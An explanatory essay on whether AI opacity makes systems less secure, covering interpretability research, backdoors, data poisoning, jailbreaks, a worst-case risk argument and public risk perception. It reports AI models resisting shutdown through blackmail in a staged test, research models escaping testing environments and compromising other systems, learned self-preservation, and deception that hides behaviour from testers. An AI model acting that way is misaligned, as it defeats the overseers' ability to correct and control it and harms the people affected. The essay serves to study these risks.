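# Opaque AI systems, fear of hidden weaknesses, and whether opacity makes AI less secure

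## What it means for an AI system to be opaque, and what counts as a vulnerability

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are opaque for two reasons. The companies that build them keep much about them secret, often including the models themselves, and even the engineers who built a model can explain only part of what it does.

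Many people find this alarming. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported in October 2026 that researchers expect the chances of "apocalyptic malfunctions" to grow if models become more capable without becoming easier to interpret. A more ordinary worry is that a system nobody can interpret may contain unnoticed flaws, and that an attacker might find one first. It is not obvious that opacity makes systems less secure, though, partly because the word covers quite different situations and partly because the attacker may understand the system no better than anyone else.

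### How training produces weights that nobody wrote

A conventional program consists of instructions that somebody wrote. If a bank's program rejects applicants who earn less than a certain amount, some line of code contains that rule, and a programmer who finds the line can read, change or delete it.

A neural network has no such lines. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it as a mathematical function composed of many small functions, called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a factor called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function.

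Engineers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect. They do not choose the weights. These usually start out as random numbers, and an algorithm then adjusts them over and over. It gives the network examples from the training data (for a language model, stretches of text with the next word hidden), measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights $w$ with

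$$w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

where $L$, the loss, measures the error, $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes of $L$ with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After a huge number of such steps the errors are small, and the engineers test the network on examples from outside the training data. At no point does anyone decide what a particular weight should be, or write down what it is for.

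Anyone who has a neural network's weights could recompute every output by hand, given enough time, but nobody has a way to get from that arithmetic to a reason for the output. A single weight of 0.0173 means nothing by itself because its effect depends on the other weights, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* puts the number of weights in a modern AI in the trillions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019), reviewers of critical software could go through all the paths in the code, or even prove mathematically that it behaves as it should, but could do far less of this with neural networks.

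Engineers could log every step of a network's training and still be unable to explain the weights it produced. Stein and Raidl separate *prediction opacity*, which concerns the patterns a finished network has encoded, from *learning opacity*, which concerns how its weights came to be what they are. They trace learning opacity to three properties of training. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the whole process depends on the training data. Since these properties are part of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible.

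### Secrecy and unreadability

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the system may be hard to understand because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

Lack of technical training probably matters a lot for what the public believes about AI. It matters much less for security, because attackers and defenders can both find someone who reads code. For security, the two kinds of opacity to distinguish are secrecy and unreadability. *Secrecy* means that someone withholds information about a system, such as its weights, its training data or the defences around it. *Unreadability* means that people cannot understand how the system works even when they have full access to it.

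Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity slightly differently, by whom it affects and to what extent. Suppose a bank rejects a credit application and tells the customer only that "the system has decided". If the bank could find out the reasons but chooses not to, Müller calls the opacity *shallow*. It is a matter of power and, in the terms above, secrecy without unreadability. *Standard* or black-box opacity also affects the bank's own experts, who cannot explain the output of a network they trained themselves.

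Müller's *deep* opacity is different and concerns data more than weights. Suppose a hospital publishes anonymised records. Its analysts can check that known methods fail to identify the patients, but they cannot know what some future method will extract, or what the records will reveal when combined with another dataset. So not even an expert can justify a promise that the data are anonymous. Müller makes this point about privacy, but a similar limit applies to security testing, because a clean result covers only the methods the testers tried.

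Secrecy and unreadability come apart in practice, as these four cases show:

| | Experts with access can read it | Experts with access cannot fully read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Public** | An open-source program, such as the Linux operating system kernel | An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download |
| **Secret** | A bank's in-house program of hand-written lending rules | A commercial chatbot model that customers reach only through a website |

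Publishing a model's weights therefore makes the model less secret but no more readable. Some secrecy often remains because developers keep the training data to themselves. Closed conventional software is the reverse case, since outsiders cannot see the code but its owner can read and repair it.

The table's columns are less clear-cut than they look. An engineer can follow any given part of a program with tens of millions of lines, but no engineer has read all of it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity *in practice*, where there is too much to go through, from opacity *in principle*, where no human could understand the system at all. They note that small machine-learning models can be transparent, and that developers may replace a large one before anyone could finish reviewing it. They count large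 neural networks as opaque in both senses. Whether this is still right became a matter of active debate in the autumn of 2026.

### How unreadable are neural networks?

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers found that some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, though they had hoped each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing. A 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image model fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, examining neurons one by one reveals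 very little about how a network works.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written a 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of such mixing. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one is willing to call "one thing".

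In 2023 an OpenAI project started by Cammarata had interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons. The blogger thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. That seems right, since the model, the tools and the criterion all changed. A fairer comparison keeps the model fixed. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The criterion still differs, but it would have to be very lax to explain the whole rise from 1.7% to 70%.

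*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, provides similar evidence from better tests. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then checked whether the descriptions predict anything. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. They also report that some neurons mix unrelated things.

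In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John the evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

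Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the October essay "not a significant update" to the big picture and found its standard for a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. His other objection, which matters more for security, is that researchers may understand much of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their understanding is complete, since a harmless-looking neuron could play a part in something harmful when it fires together with another.

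The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even a perfect list of a network's concepts would not let people read its weights as they read a program. Many concepts share the same limited channels inside the network, so strong connections can exist between concepts that never interact. A reader of the weights would mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism when it is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's performance.

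Neural networks are more readable than specialists believed in 2023, at least one neuron at a time, but nobody can yet read a whole large model. A partial reading is already of some use to defenders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that looking at neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Showing that a model contains nothing hidden is much harder, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviours would escape any feasible inspection.

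### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attacks

A *weakness* is any internal property that could make a system fail. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can reach and exploit. Suppose a spam filter misjudges every message longer than a million words. This is a weakness, but spammers can't exploit it if the mail server rejects such messages before they reach the filter. If the filter also misjudges messages containing a long passage from a novel, that is a vulnerability, because any spammer can paste one in.

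What an attacker can do depends on their access to the system. A spammer with an ordinary account on the mail service has *black-box access*, meaning they can only send messages and see which ones arrive. If the filter is an open-weight model, the spammer can download it and has *white-box access*, meaning they can also inspect the weights and internal activity. They can then use the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights to work out how to change a message, even if they have no idea what any weight is for.

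Attacks also differ in when they happen. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a finished model mishandles it, such as a scam message whose spelling the spammer adjusts until it gets through the filter. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by opening thousands of accounts and marking scams as "not spam" so that the next version of the filter learns to accept them. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. A filter with a backdoor might work normally for years but let through any message that contains one odd phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a dishonest employee with access to the weights could plant one in other ways.

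OpenAI's activation atlases are maps of what groups of neurons in an image model jointly represent. Researchers used them to study how a model tells woks from frying pans, and found that it relied partly on the food, with noodles counting in favour of a wok. Pasting noodles into the corner of a picture fooled the model 45% of the time. The reliance on noodles is a weakness, but it becomes a vulnerability only where someone gains from the mistake and can supply the picture. The researchers found this weakness, and could exploit it, because they could look inside the model and understand what they saw.

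### Four claims about opacity

When people say that opaque AI is dangerous, they tend to run several claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

- Opacity makes people expect the worst of a system.
- Opacity lets more weaknesses arise, because developers cannot see what they are building.
- Opacity hides weaknesses from defenders, who therefore fail to repair them.
- Opacity hides weaknesses from attackers, who therefore fail to exploit them.

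The claim about expectations concerns people's minds, and it could hold for a system that is perfectly sound. The other three concern the system's security, and there the effects on defenders and on attackers pull in opposite directions. A toy calculation makes the problem plain. Let a system have $N$ weaknesses. Defenders find and repair each with probability $d$, and attackers find each with probability $a$, independently of the defenders. The expected number that attackers find and defenders have missed is

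$$N \cdot a \cdot (1-d)$$

If a system has 100 weaknesses, and defenders find 80% of them while attackers independently find 10%, attackers will on average find two that the defenders missed. If opacity halves both sides' chances, to 40% and 5%, that number rises to three, so the system is less secure. But if the defenders would have found only 20%, the same halving reduces the number from 8 to 4.5. In this model, halving both chances makes the system less secure only if the defenders would otherwise have found more than two thirds of the weaknesses. These figures are invented, and real attackers and defenders often find the same flaws because they use the same tools. Still, the example shows that whether opacity helps or harms security depends on quantities that have to be measured.

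The kind of opacity also matters. Secrecy mainly affects outsiders. It lowers $a$ without hindering the owner's inspectors, but it also shuts out friendly strangers who might have reported a flaw. Cryptographers have long advised against relying on the secrecy of anything except a key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Unreadability affects everyone, and it may well hinder defenders more, because an attacker needs only one input that works and can look for it by trial and error, while a defender who wants to rule out every such input has to understand the system.

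## The argument from a system nobody can read to the worst case

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes it as the "scariest" truth about large language models that the companies building them do not know exactly why or how they work. The fear rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The system is too large for anyone to inspect completely.
2. Tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs it could receive.
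3. An attacker does not send inputs at random, but picks one that does damage.
4. So a clean test record puts no limit on the harm an attacker could do.

Many people go further than the four numbered steps and conclude that the worst is likely. The steps hold up fairly well, but this conclusion does not follow from them.

### Who makes the argument

Most of this argument appears in Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, starts by contrasting AI with ordinary software, whose behaviour somebody programmed. He infers that AI developers cannot predict harmful behaviour well and therefore struggle to rule it out.

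The essay also covers deliberate attacks. Developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of ways to *jailbreak* it, or trick it into giving help its developers meant it to refuse. The only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to try it. Amodei thinks that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Amodei admitted that opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence of danger. Researchers cannot catch a model thinking deceitfully, and they cannot rely on questioning it because a deceptive model could lie. He wrote that models had behaved unexpectedly, but that none of this was a major concern yet.

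That last judgement now looks out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that research models got out of their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Holz objects to secrecy, while Amodei objects to AI systems that nobody can read. Bengio and Stix (2025) are also concerned with secrecy. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, they call companies' internal, often private, development of AI a serious threat to society.

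In a *Science* editorial discussed in Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), Eric Horvitz and Robert West warn that people may come to depend on AI systems they can neither understand nor guide. They also foresee a growing imbalance as the systems learn more about what moves people, including their fears, and people find them harder to follow. Progress in interpretability is some evidence against this, though it is far from complete. Amodei reports that researchers found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

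### A million clean tests

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot a million messages, drawn at random from the kind users send, and it handles every one properly. How often could it still fail?

Let $p$ be the share of such messages on which it fails. If the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. It falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

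If a system passes a million tests without a failure, its developer can use the *rule of three* from statistics to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 messages per million. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of a million tests with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be zero, but a service that answers a billion messages a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be within the limit.

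Now suppose that someone has planted a backdoor in the chatbot. The trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model handles text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences is

$$(10^5)^5 = 10^{25}$$

If the developer tests a million random five-token strings, the chance of hitting the trigger is about $10^6/10^{25}$, or 1 in $10^{19}$. Longer test messages hardly help. A message of 1,000 tokens contains 996 five-token sequences, so a million such messages cover about a billion sequences, and the chance is still about 1 in $10^{16}$. A machine that tried a billion sequences every second would need more than 300 million years to try all $10^{25}$ possible sequences.

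(Real messages are not random strings. A trigger such as "thank you very much indeed" would soon turn up by accident, so anyone who wants a backdoor to stay hidden will choose words that nobody would otherwise put together.)

The developer's conclusion is correct, because a chatbot that fails on one string in $10^{25}$ has a failure rate far below 3 in a million. But an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, which makes the failure rate 100%.

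It helps to write the two kinds of risk separately. Let $h(x)$ be the harm that results from input $x$, let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that an attacker is able to send. Then

$$\text{average risk} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)], \qquad \text{adversarial risk} = \max_{x \in A} h(x)$$

Random testing can establish how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, at least while people keep using it as the tests assumed. Multiplying that rate by an estimate of the average harm per failure gives the average risk. Random testing can't establish the adversarial risk, because the greatest harm may come from a single input that no test included.

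The inputs that testers choose can be very different from ordinary ones, as an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 shows. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, describes the experiment as stage-managed drama. The testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company, then gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. The model responded with blackmail in 84% of runs. Salvaggio objects that the prompt left it only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown.

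The objection that the scenario was staged is fair if the experiment is taken as evidence about everyday use. It is weaker when the concern is adversarial risk, because an attacker can stage a scenario too. A million everyday messages would probably have contained nothing like this scenario, so the developer would have seen no blackmail.

### Possible and likely

Clean tests cannot rule out a five-token backdoor. How likely is it, then, that there is one?

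Suppose someone puts the chance at 1% before any testing. A clean run of a million tests is almost exactly as probable with the backdoor as without it, so by Bayes' rule the chance afterwards is still 1%. The tests give no reassurance, but they give no cause for alarm either. The 1% has to come from other evidence, such as who had access to the training data and the weights, what they stood to gain, and how often people have found backdoors in similar models. Someone who moves from "nobody can rule it out" to "it is probably there" has skipped this step. (Why people might do so is a question for psychology.)

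There is a better reason to expect trouble from behaviour that nobody planted. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* reports a note by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on how training can instil goals that no developer chose. A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers do not know everything it learns. When they later reward behaviour they like, they may unknowingly reward something else that happened alongside it. Bengio's example is self-preservation. Nobody gives a model that goal, but a model could still acquire it, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal and self-preservation is a common theme in the text the model learns from.

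This makes it quite likely that a large model has some unintended tendencies, but it doesn't make any particular catastrophe likely. A tendency learned from a large part of the training data will also probably appear on many different inputs, so testers are much more likely to find it than to find a planted trigger. The exception is a deceptive model, which would pass by behaving well only when it detects a test.

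The backdoor example also makes the worst-case argument look stronger than it is, because its attacker already knows the trigger. An outsider would have to guess among the same $10^{25}$ strings as the tester, and would fail just as surely. People do find jailbreaks, so jailbreaks must be either far more common than one string in $10^{25}$ or much easier to search for. In both cases, defenders can look for them too.

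Attackers still have an advantage in numbers. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate jailbreaks and its developers find and block 99% of them, an excellent result by any ordinary standard. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the remaining ten, independently, will find at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

### Software, people and medicines

If the argument showed that large neural networks are probably disastrous, it would show the same of much else that people rely on.

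A dishonest programmer could add a line of code that makes a web browser hand over control of the computer whenever a page contains a certain 25-character string. Random testing would miss this backdoor as surely as it misses the five-token trigger, and no single person has read all the code of a large browser. Yet people do their banking in browsers, and few conclude from the size of the code that a disaster is coming.

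The parallel is imperfect because an engineer can search a browser's code for that kind of line and delete it, whereas a neural network has no such line to find. Cryptographers have proved that some planted backdoors would go undetected even in a full inspection of the weights. The comparison with software still undermines the conclusion that the worst is likely, but defenders have fewer ways to look for weaknesses when they can't read the weights.

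Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers to compare AI systems with people. Salvaggio quotes him as saying that nobody understands a brain neuron by neuron, yet we know that people can follow rules and explain why they think something. Employers also manage staff without knowing everything they think. A bank can't know whether a cashier would steal if the right person offered a bribe, so it limits how much cash the cashier can reach and has someone else count the till.

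Some of this carries over to AI. But a trigger works on every copy of a model, unlike a bribe to a single cashier, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights can practice the attack thousands of times in private without being reported. Salvaggio partly agrees with Altman, but replies that people outside the industry don't know which rules the models follow, and that this is a policy decision by the companies.

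Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That seems a little strong, since medicine has similar cases. The makers of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, state in its official leaflet that its mechanism is unknown. Doctors can still prescribe it because trials have measured its overall effects on patients, including the average risk. Average risk is mostly what matters for a medicine, since nobody goes looking for the one patient it would kill, but somebody may well look for the rare cases in which an AI system fails.

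### Who can reach the weakness

The harm also depends on what an attacker can send, which is the set $A$ in the formula, and on what the model can do afterwards. If a backdoor makes a chatbot insult the person who typed the trigger, the harm is small. If the same model reads a company's incoming email and can make payments, a stranger could email it the trigger and empty the company's account.

A developer can reduce adversarial risk by restricting what goes into a model and what it is allowed to do, even without understanding its weights. These restrictions make the model less useful. Amodei notes that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes there could be very harmful.

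### Whether talk of black boxes discourages scrutiny

Grandinetti raises a different kind of objection in a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, arguing that the picture of AI as an unreadable box is itself harmful. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime*, the article aims to resist implicit pressure from big technology companies not to "look under the hood" and to leave decisions about AI to experts. It does this by examining the code of commonly used models. In one example, ice cream sales and murder rates have a correlation of 0.924, and only someone who examines what went into the model will notice that it leaves out temperature.

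But these models are linear regressions and decision trees, which anyone with some training can read. Grandinetti's objection is strong where people call a simple lending model a black box out of habit, or because it suits the lender. It is weaker for a language model with billions of weights, because people who inspect one do not understand most of what they find.

Salvaggio makes a related point that does apply to language models. Companies decide what training data to use, how to assess it and what standing instructions to give a model, and they could publish all of this. When people call a model a mysterious black box, what companies keep secret can be mistaken for what nobody can read. Salvaggio thinks such talk also feeds fears of doom that draw attention away from harm to real people. This seems right about much of the public debate, but it doesn't address the problem of someone who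 has the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Security engineers routinely assume a capable adversary, even for systems they understand well, and this is their reply to the charge that worst-case thinking is itself a bias. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, for example, they assume that the enemy already knows how a cipher works. They need not expect this to be true, just as a locksmith can test a new lock against the best available picks without expecting a master burglar. Average security would also be a poor guide, because an attacker who tries every way in will get in through the weakest one.

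But engineers who work this way also write down what the adversary can do, in a *threat model*. It specifies which inputs the adversary can send, how many attempts they get, whether they have the weights, and whether they had a hand in the training. An adversary with no limits can defeat every system, readable or not, so assuming one tells us nothing about opacity. When the adversary has limits, the difficulty of an attack can vary enormously depending on what those limits are. An adversary who planted the five-token trigger needs one message to set it off, while one who can only guess needs, on average, about five million billion billion.

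## Surveys and experiments on how people judge opaque systems

People often go from "nobody can rule out a hidden weakness" to "there probably is one", and psychologists and economists had explanations for this long before chatbots. A popular explanation, which Jones (2026) gives in *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms*, is that people do not trust what they do not understand. There is some truth in this, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect, and people also trust many systems they do not understand at all.

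### Dread, ambiguity and vivid outcomes

In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked experts and several groups of laypeople to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings correlated closely with annual deaths from each one, but the laypeople's ratings correlated only loosely. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts considered it much less risky.

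The difference seems to come from how people imagined a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the next year. (This comparison is a little unfair to the public, because "prompt" deaths leave out cancers that appear years later.)

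Participants also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as how familiar and how controllable they were. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two factors. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic called the factors *dread risk* and *unknown risk*. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or if its harm appears only after a delay.

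Opacity belongs under unknown risk, but dread was a better predictor of how risky people thought something was. On Slovic's map, microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk and low on dread, and few people worried much about them. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic in *Rating the Risks*, so it is hard to tell how much of the fear came from not understanding it. AI poses the same difficulty because it is new and hard to understand, and many people also think it could kill them.

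A risk can be "poorly understood" because the science is hard to follow or because there aren't enough answers yet. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists these as separate causes of fear. A chatbot's customers face both problems, while its engineers mainly lack answers.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a purer case of not knowing in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody reveals. Let $b$ be the share of all the balls that are black. A player draws one ball and can choose among these bets:

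| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | $b$, somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | $1-b$, somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C. If they were going by an estimate of $b$, the first preference would mean that

$$\tfrac{1}{3} > b$$

and the second would mean that

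$$\tfrac{2}{3} > 1-b, \quad\text{so}\quad b > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

No value of $b$ satisfies both. People are avoiding the bets whose odds they do not know, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

One possible explanation for these choices is that people judge each bet by the worst possible mix of balls for that bet. Bet B is then worth nothing, because there may be no black balls, and bet C wins only a third of the time, because there may be no yellow ones. The urn cannot lack both colours, so someone who chooses this way assumes the worst about each bet without holding one consistent belief about the urn. Likewise, a hospital might prefer a scanner that misses 3% of tumours to an opaque one that misses somewhere between 1% and 5%, even if its best guess for the opaque scanner is also 3%. The choice would not show that the hospital expects the opaque scanner to miss more tumours.

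People can also disregard odds they know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this *probability neglect* in 2002. When an outcome is vivid enough, people react to it and give little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median amounts were $1 and $18. Opacity isn't necessary for probability neglect but probably makes it easier, since there is no agreed probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

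### What polls ask about AI

Recent polls show that Americans worry about AI and security. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the autumn of 2026, 73% saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Gallup poll a year earlier, nearly nine in ten said foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

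These questions are about outcomes, which people can fear for reasons unrelated to opacity. Somebody may expect AI to hack secure systems simply because it is good at hacking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, which could happen even if everyone fully understood the models.

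A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September is closer to the topic of secrecy. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the question was about the companies' efforts rather than their secrecy, and the poll came at an unusual time. OpenAI had disclosed only that summer that its models had escaped from testing, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about extinction. In the poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

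Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about a much wider range of possibilities in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which *AI & Society* published in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. They wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years and gave a random 15 to each of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Participants rated, among other things, how likely each scenario was and how much risk it posed to them personally. The scale below runs from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk).

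| In 10 years, AI… | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 43.9 | 18.1 | −24.2 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | 30.7 | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | 77.8 | 67.7 | 90.5 |
| explains its decisions | 11.3 | −50.8 | −0.1 | 30.2 |
| Average of all 71 scenarios | 34.7 | 19.3 | 12.7 | 25.2 |

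The public saw more risk than the experts on average and thought a loss of control much more likely, but the experts were more worried about criminals.

The scenario in which AI explains its decisions is the closest this survey comes to a question about opacity. If people feared AI mainly because they cannot see its reasons, they should find an AI that gives reasons very reassuring. The experts did, rating it the second least risky of all 71 scenarios, after a humorous AI. The public also rated it towards the safe end, but about the same as an AI that promotes innovation (11.8), so explanations do not seem to have reassured them much. This comparison is fairly rough, because each person rated only 15 scenarios, leaving about 230 members of the public and only 25 experts per scenario, and because Brauner and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their ratings.

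The gap between experts and the public may not be due to the experts' understanding of AI, because the experts were also younger, were mostly men, and had chosen to work on AI. Other studies that Brauner and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, people with more technological competence trusted AI more, while in another, people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

None of these surveys separates opacity from the other causes of worry. To do that, researchers would have to keep the system and its performance the same and change only how much of the system people can see.

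### Showing people how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, which in one version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

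Seeing the formula made little difference to trust. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-factor formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people given an eight-factor black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

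The third experiment used a more sensitive measure. Participants first gave their own estimates, then saw the model's and could revise. If someone started at $1 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million, they had moved halfway towards the model's estimate. People moved about as far towards a black box as towards the simple, visible formula. They also moved about as far when the researchers labelled the black box's predictions as a human expert's. This counts against the idea that people distrust an algorithm just because they cannot see inside it, at least once they have seen how it performs.

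The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because the bathrooms alone added over $1 million. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting this error than people with the black box, and stayed closer to the bad prediction, even though the formula showed why the price was too high.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where people looked at and priced each apartment before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but largely disappeared when the researchers showed people a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

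These participants were laypeople using a linear formula, so the result may not apply to engineers working with a neural network. Reading a model can also still help people find its weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by noticing how much each bathroom added to the formula's predicted price. Security auditors and attackers are in much the same position as the researchers, because they are looking for weaknesses, whereas the participants were pricing apartments.

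### Explanations that explain nothing

Most people will never see a large model's weights and could not use them if they did. They see explanations instead, which can change their trust in the system without giving them any information about it.

Ellen Langer and colleagues found a similar effect in 1978. When an experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let them copy a few pages first, 60% agreed. When the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93% agreed. The added words didn't help when the favour was bigger.

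Researchers call explanations like this *placebic*, after placebos, and have tried them with AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such studies, whose results were mixed. In one, placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. In another, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. The same research team had earlier given people chess puzzles with explanations from an AI assistant, and those who got useful explanations did significantly better on later tests than those who got placebic ones. So testing what people have learned can distinguish real explanations from empty ones, even when measuring their trust does not.

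A misleading explanation can do more harm than an empty one. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 people with expertise in the subject judged a black-box model from different explanations of it. Some explanations led people to trust the model, but those who saw how it actually worked did not trust it. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender.

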